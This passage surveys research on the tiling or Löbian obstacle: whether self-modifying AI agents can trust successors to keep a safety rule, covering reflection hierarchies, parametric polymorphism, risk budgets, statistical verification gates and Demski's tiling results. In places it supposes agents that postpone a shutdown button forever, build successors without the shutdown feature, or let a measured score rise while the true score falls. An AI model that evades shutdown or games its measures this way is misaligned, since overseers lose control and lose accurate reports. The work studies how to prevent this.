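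For example, suppose the steps have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from the one at which it presses the button. If it waits even one step, it loses the first ½ and can get at most ½ in total. If it presses at once, it has collected ¾ after two steps. The agent can't justify waiting, because two steps are enough to show that waiting is worse.

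Discounting changes the goal, though, because the agent must treat events far enough in the future as almost worthless. A designer who wants a civilisation to last indefinitely may not agree that lasting a very long time and then ending is nearly as good.

### How much trust an endless sequence allows

Fallenstein's sequence is not the most trusting one possible. We can state the limit using logicians' classification of statements. If ψ is checkable, "for every k, ψ(k)" is a Π₁ statement and "for some k, ψ(k)" is a Σ₁ statement. Each further alternation between "every" and "some" raises the subscript by one, so "for every k there is an l such that …" is Π₂ and "there is a k such that for every l …" is Σ₂. A theory is *m*-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πₘ statement. For theories like these, this is equivalent to all its Σₘ theorems being true, and also to all its Πₘ₊₁ theorems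 being true. Ordinary consistency is the case *m* = 0.

For sequences that a computer can list, the answer is known.

- **_m_ = 0.** There are endless sequences of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had shown this long before Fallenstein's note, in answer to a question from Haim Gaifman. They also showed that Peano arithmetic can never prove, of such a sequence, that every member proves the next consistent.
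- **_m_ = 1.** There are endless sequences of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the next 1-consistent, as Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, prove.
- **_m_ = 2.** No such sequence exists, by another theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh.

They prove the last result by contradiction. Suppose there is such a sequence, and remove its first theory. The rest is still such a sequence, and the first theory is consistent with the statement that it is one. This reasoning works inside a weak theory of arithmetic with the added axiom "there is such a sequence", so that theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so there is no such sequence. Complete trust includes trust about Σ₂ statements, so this theorem is stronger than the one about the button.

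Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov each asked whether an endless sequence of this kind could exist if no computer could list it. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, show that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. The formula can list the axioms of each theory, or it can give the number of a program that lists them. The second option has two versions. In the "uniform" version, Tₙ must prove that the theory listed by whatever program the formula picks out for n + 1 is *m*-consistent. In the "non-uniform" version, Tₙ must prove this for the actual program, named directly. The table gives their results for sequences of *m*-consistent theories, each containing Peano arithmetic and proving the next *m*-consistent.

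| Description of the sequence | Exists | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms listed | by a Σₘ formula, for every *m* ≥ 0; by a Πₘ₋₁ formula, for every *m* ≥ 2 | by a Σₘ₋₁ formula, for any *m* ≥ 2 |
| Programs, uniform | by a Πₘ formula, for every *m* ≥ 0 | by a Σₘ formula, for any *m* ≥ 2 |
| Programs, non-uniform | by a computable rule, for *m* = 0 and *m* = 1 | by a Σₘ formula, for any *m* ≥ 2, if each Tₙ proves that the formula picks out a next program |

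Łełyk and Walsh also report that Albert Visser constructed a sequence of theories in 1988 in which each completely trusts the next. Like the later sequence by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, it is consistent but unsound.

If each program in a line computes its successor's code without outside input, a computer can list the whole line, so the limit for such lines is *m* = 1. This limit is more favorable to duties than Fallenstein's sequence, because "somebody presses the button at some step" is a Σ₁ statement if pressing is checkable, and 1-consistent theories prove only true Σ₁ statements.

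The paradox doesn't return when agents can search for only a limited time. Suppose agent n looks for a proof in Tₙ that a later agent will press, gives up after a fixed number of steps, and presses if it has found nothing. Whether it presses can then be checked. If nobody from agent n onwards ever pressed, agent n would have found a proof of a false Σ₁ statement, which is impossible if Tₙ is 1-consistent. So somebody does press. Every Tₙ proves that the next theory can be trusted, but these proofs must get longer along the sequence. Eventually an agent reaches its limit before finding one and presses, possibly after a great many others have put it off.

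If proof searches are unlimited, "agent m presses" means that no proof exists. That is a Π₁ statement, so "some later agent presses" becomes Σ₂. A duty to bring about a state of affairs that then lasts forever also has Σ₂ form. There is no computable sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that all Σ₂ theorems of the next are true.

### One theory and an unknown number

Fallenstein also proposed parametric polymorphism, a method that lets every generation use the same theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe it in their paper on the Löbian obstacle. The name comes from a programming technique in which one piece of code works for many types of data. In Fallenstein's method, one proof works for many values of a number κ.

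Let K be Peano arithmetic with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some unspecified number, and with these axioms, one for each formula φ:

if κ > 0 and K proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

K therefore trusts its own theorems, but loses one step each time it does. The axioms mention K itself, which is harmless for the reasons Stiennon gives.

Let Polymorph take the chocolate and accept Y if and only if K proves "Y is safe for κ steps". As with Stepper, "safe for κ steps" means that nobody in the first κ generations refuses chocolate. K can prove that Polymorph is safe for κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ > 0, then for any Y that Polymorph accepts, K proves that Y is safe for κ steps, so by the axiom Y is safe for κ − 1 steps. Polymorph takes the chocolate too, which adds one step and makes Polymorph safe for κ steps. Because K can prove this, Polymorph accepts its own copies.

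The designer can show by induction that every theorem of K is true whatever number we put in for κ.

1. If κ is 0, the extra axioms are true because they apply only when κ > 0. So all the theorems are true as well.
2. Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is n. When κ is n + 1, the axioms state that if K proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. This is what we have just supposed, so the axioms are true, and the theorems are too.

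If K proves that Y is safe for κ steps, Y is therefore safe for any number of steps, and Polymorph is a winner.

Polymorph can't carry out this induction in K. If φ is "0 = 1", the axiom implies that K is consistent if κ > 0. So if K could prove κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent theory can't do. As far as Polymorph can prove, κ might be 0, and "safe for κ steps" might guarantee nothing. Polymorph builds its successors as though nothing after step κ mattered, and only the designer knows that this is good enough.

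The method also requires a goal that divides into steps, so it does not help with open-ended duties. Suppose the rule is to press the button within κ + 1 steps. A proof that a plan meets this rule must hold when κ is 0, so the plan must include pressing the button at the first step. Polymorph could never leave the button to a successor, however good its reasons for waiting.

### Real lines are finite

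If a line has a last agent and the agents know which one it is, the last one will press the button, and a finite tower of theories provides all the trust they need. Since nobody will ever build an endless line, the button could be seen as only a puzzle about infinity, where many otherwise good methods of reasoning fail.

But this helps only if the agents know when the line will end. Suppose the hardware will wear out after a thousand agents, but the designer doesn't know this and has given the agents a model of the world in which there is always a next agent. If they trust their successors completely, they can all reason as the agents in the endless line did, and the hardware will fail before any of them presses the button. A single machine can also form a long line, because in Fallenstein and Soares's model it adds an agent with every decision.

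A designer could give the agents an upper limit that is certainly large enough, such as 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The last agent would then know that it had to press the button. But every agent before it could still prove that waiting was safe, so the button might stay unpressed for longer than any machine will last.

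## Inheritance without proof: confidence, evidence and weaker logics

### Small risks over many generations

A parent could accept a successor that will very probably obey, just as people seldom demand proof before they give someone else a job to do. A comment on *Working through a small tiling result* suggests this for the chocolate game. The parent would only have to prove that, if generation n takes the chocolate, generation n + 1 takes it with probability greater than 1 − εₙ. The risks εₙ must shrink fast enough that the product of all the 1 − εₙ stays close to one.

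The risk of losing the rule needs to shrink over the generations because constant risks accumulate. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of losing the rule, the probability that a line is still intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, after 100 generations and below 1 per cent after 459. If the risks are instead 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent, 0.125 per cent and so on, they add up to 1 per cent. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so even an endless line stays intact with probability at least 99 per cent.

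Risks can also shrink too slowly. If they are 1/101, 1/102, 1/103 and so on, the chance that the line is intact after N generations is 100/(100 + N), which is a half after 100 generations and a tenth after 900. An endless line has a chance of surviving only if its risks have a finite sum.

(Strictly, what a generation can lose is the base rule, or a safe way of choosing successors. On the behavioural reading, an agent whose descendants will break the rule never carried it.)

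A clause with a fixed tolerance, such as "build only agents with at most a 1 per cent chance of losing this rule", therefore lets the rule die out even if every agent follows it. For the risk to shrink with each generation, the clause must either mention the generation number, like the counter in the line X₀, X₁, X₂, …, or hand down a risk budget. A parent with a budget of 1 per cent could use half in building its successor and pass on the rest with the same instruction.

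The budget also has to cover every successor. If each agent builds two successors, the number of agents doubles in each generation while the risk per agent halves, so each generation adds a total risk of 1 per cent. If the agents fail independently, the chance that all of them are intact after 100 generations is back to about 37 per cent.

### What would justify a shrinking risk

The parent also needs a reason to think that the risks are that small. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) works out the requirements for a machine that replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. Each test compares a proposed change with the current version on a stated measure. In one version, the k-th test may wrongly approve a change with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)). These limits add up to δ, so the chance of ever approving a change that is no improvement is at most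 δ.

The guarantee holds only if the measure stays the same and each test uses evidence that remains valid after the machine has picked its candidate. The evaluator, the access to test data and the record of the budget must also form a protected layer that no change can rewrite. This last condition assumes much of what an inheritance clause is supposed to achieve. In the chocolate game, each successor brings its own acceptance test, so nothing is protected unless every generation chooses to keep it.

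Stricter error limits require relatively few extra observations when the improvement to be detected stays the same size, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/limit. Ruling out rare breaches takes far more. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a successor breaks the rule in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, a parent needs about 600 trials without a breach. If the permitted rate halves in each generation, the tenth generation needs about 300,000 trials and the twentieth more than 300 million. Even then, 95 per cent confidence is far too low if the total risk allowed across all generations is 1 per cent.

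The trials must also resemble the situations the successor will meet. A program that accepts only one loser among all possible programs would pass almost any sample. And a test may measure the wrong thing, as in the chain Moser and colleagues describe, where the measured score rises while the true score falls.

Strict tests have another cost, which is that they reject good successors. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers gates that judge proposals by measured features on which safe and unsafe proposals overlap. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th proposal if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ be the chance that it accepts the proposal if it is safe. Scrivens wants the δₙ to have a finite sum and the TPRₙ an infinite one, so that the system stays safe and keeps improving. But the overlap implies that

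TPRₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β

for constants C and β, with β less than 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p > 1, then under a further condition on the overlap the TPRₙ also have a finite sum, and the gate eventually accepts almost nothing.

In Scrivens's main example, the features of safe and unsafe proposals follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart. A gate whose δₙ add up to 1 over a million proposals will accept at most 87 of them on average, even if all are safe. If the δₙ add up to 1 per cent over 100 proposals, the same formula limits the average number accepted to about a third of one proposal.

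In these figures, δₙ is the risk if the proposal is unsafe. A parent that designs its successors carefully may rarely propose an unsafe one, which would make its actual risk much lower. Scrivens also shows that a gate can avoid the trade-off if a region is known to contain no unsafe proposals. One such gate starts from a controller known to be safe, calculates how far its parameters can move before it could hit an obstacle, and accepts any controller closer than that. The gate therefore relies on a proof that programs similar to a safe one also behave safely in a fixed list of situations. The proof doesn't cover which successors those programs would choose.

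### Agents that see no reason to change themselves

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach for different reasons. Demski thinks probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious. Demski also thinks that maximising expected value is a better description of agents than proving a safety condition for every action.

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The procrastination paradox, however, does reappear in some probabilistic systems. Under the paper's definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent's earlier stages trust its later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties.

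Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. One version chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, such as a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, there is another with the same outward behaviour but no modification. In this second policy, the robot pretends to solder and later does what the rewired robot would have done. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's short proof assumes that the world is fair, in the sense that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with the modification.

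They find this unsatisfying, because a single choice settles everything and leaves no later decision to trust. Their main theorem concerns a version that chooses one action at a time, without knowing what it will choose in other situations. This agent can have good reason to modify itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red, although always pressing green would pay more.

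The theorem therefore needs assumptions that rule out such failures. It assumes that a modification can fix the agent's response to only one other observation, and that making the modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then giving that response anyway. It also assumes that the agent knows it will choose by maximising expected utility, and that its choices in different situations are compatible. The strongest assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", is that the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the corresponding part of the best combined plan, even though it doesn't know what that choice will be.

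The proof compares a modification *m*, which would force response *a* later, with leaving the agent alone.

1. By fairness, *m* is worth the same as pretending to make *m* and responding with *a* anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any response later.
3. By the faith assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later response to its own future choice.
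4. Because its choices fit together and it knows how it decides, that is what will happen if it takes the best ordinary action now. So *m* is no better than that action.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call their results sketches and criticise the faith assumption themselves. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

The theorem protects whatever the agent maximises, which may not include a rule of conduct. An agent that wants itself and its descendants to accept as much chocolate as possible would build a successor that refuses one piece now to get two later, and would therefore lose the chocolate game. The utility-indifference agent from the first section could keep its utility function unchanged and still build machines without the shutdown feature. The words "not strictly prefer" also allow ties, so an agent may drop a rule whenever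 doing so doesn't reduce its utility.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the faith assumption. If the agent expects its later choice to fall short of the best plan by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε. Under further assumptions, an agent that learns from experience can make the average shortfall tend to zero.

An inherited rule needs a stronger guarantee than an average error that shrinks towards zero. An agent that makes a mistake in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on errs in about 1 per cent of its first 1,024 rounds, and the share keeps falling, but the mistakes never stop and any of them could be irreversible. One version of the result also requires the agent to try every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, which it can't do under a rule that forbids one of them.

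The follow-up leaves open what happens when the successor has its own beliefs, as a newly built agent usually would. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes Demski's research to prospective fellows, still mentions "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

### Where the probabilities come from

Payor's reply to the comment on *Working through a small tiling result* raises a problem for all these proposals. A parent needs some reason to believe that its probability distribution is sensible about the safety questions that matter. A high probability doesn't supply that reason by itself, because an agent that assigns 99.9 per cent to "Y is good" may be wrong about Y.

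The best answer Payor knows is logical induction, a computable but impractical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. In the long run, a logical inductor's probabilities come to agree with what it expects its own later probabilities to be. But this guarantee allows a finite amount of error, and Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note that the early beliefs can be almost anything. This matters because a parent has to decide at some definite time, and accepting a single loser makes it a loser. Payor suspects that logic could also achieve anything probability can achieve here, once someone finds the missing pieces.

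### Assertible instead of true

One can also keep the proofs and change what an agent may do with them. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine M that may perform an action once it has verified a sentence φ. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory T and reports that it has proved φ. M then knows that φ is provable, but because of Löb's theorem it can't in general conclude that φ is true, so it has to check the whole proof even though it already knows the check will succeed. Allowing M to act on "φ is provable" as well as on φ doesn't quite solve this, because M might prove that at least one of the two holds without proving either.

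Weaver adds a predicate to T, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. M may infer "φ is assertible" from φ, but not φ from "φ is assertible". M also can't assume that every sentence either is assertible or isn't, so the logic lacks the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility.

The ban on going back from "X is assertible" to X prevents a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would not be assertible, but the permitted step from L to "L is assertible" would make it assertible. M can therefore conclude that L is false, which means that L is assertible. If M could go back from "L is assertible" to L, it could infer the sentence it had just refuted. The law of excluded middle would cause a similar problem.

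The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If T is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, even when "it is assertible that" is repeated any number of times. Weaver then lets "φ is assertible" permit any action that φ permits. Löb's theorem still holds, but M no longer needs to infer "true" from "provable", and it can act on its assistant's conclusions one at a time.

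That is enough for a successor that only proves theorems. A successor that acts is harder to approve, because the parent must endorse in advance every decision the successor might make. If the successor may act after proving that its action makes the goal assertible, the parent can prove only that it is assertible that the goal is assertible, and each further generation adds another layer of assertibility.

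Weaver handles the layers with unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, where each number is one less than the previous one. Agent i may act if it can prove its action leads to the goal under κᵢ layers of "assertible". The parent's extra layer makes up the difference between κ₂ and κ₁, so each agent in an endless line can approve the next, and all of them reason in the same theory. Ordinary whole numbers can't descend forever, so the κᵢ must be nonstandard. Weaver thinks something like this is probably unavoidable.

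The parent can therefore endorse a line of successors, but only in this weaker sense, since it never proves that they will reach the goal. The scheme allows every agent to merely activate the next one, so an open-ended duty might never get done.

### Agents that don't always know what they believe

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to block the derivation of Löb's theorem. The paper's logics describe what an agent knows and believes, so □φ now means "the agent believes φ" or "the agent knows φ". The derivation needs a self-referring sentence and the three facts about □ from the earlier proof. Ahrenbach gives up the third, that □φ implies □□φ. An agent may then believe something without believing that it believes it, and the derivation fails at the step that uses the third fact.

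Ahrenbach replaces it with a weaker condition. In the first of two logics, an agent believes φ only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows φ. In the second, only its knowledge has to leave that possibility open.

Prover can't use this, because the third fact is a theorem about proofs in T and Prover's designer can't remove it. The logics would suit an agent that forms its beliefs in some other way. Even for that agent, avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that an agent knows every theorem. Let ψ be the sentence "the agent does not know ψ".

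1. If the agent knew ψ, ψ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore doesn't know ψ.
2. This is exactly what ψ states, so ψ is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows ψ, which contradicts step 1.

This is a version of the knower paradox, which the logicians David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. It never uses the fact which Ahrenbach gives up. The logics are safe if they contain no sentences like ψ, but Ahrenbach argues that a logic for reflective agents should include self-referring sentences. The small model Ahrenbach uses to show that Löb's theorem fails contains no such sentences.

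Ahrenbach proves nothing about successors. The axioms would let a parent conclude, one sentence at a time, that whatever its successor Y knows is true, but only because they assume this of every agent. They don't cover what Y will do or build, and they give the parent no way to tell from Y's source code whether the assumption holds for Y.
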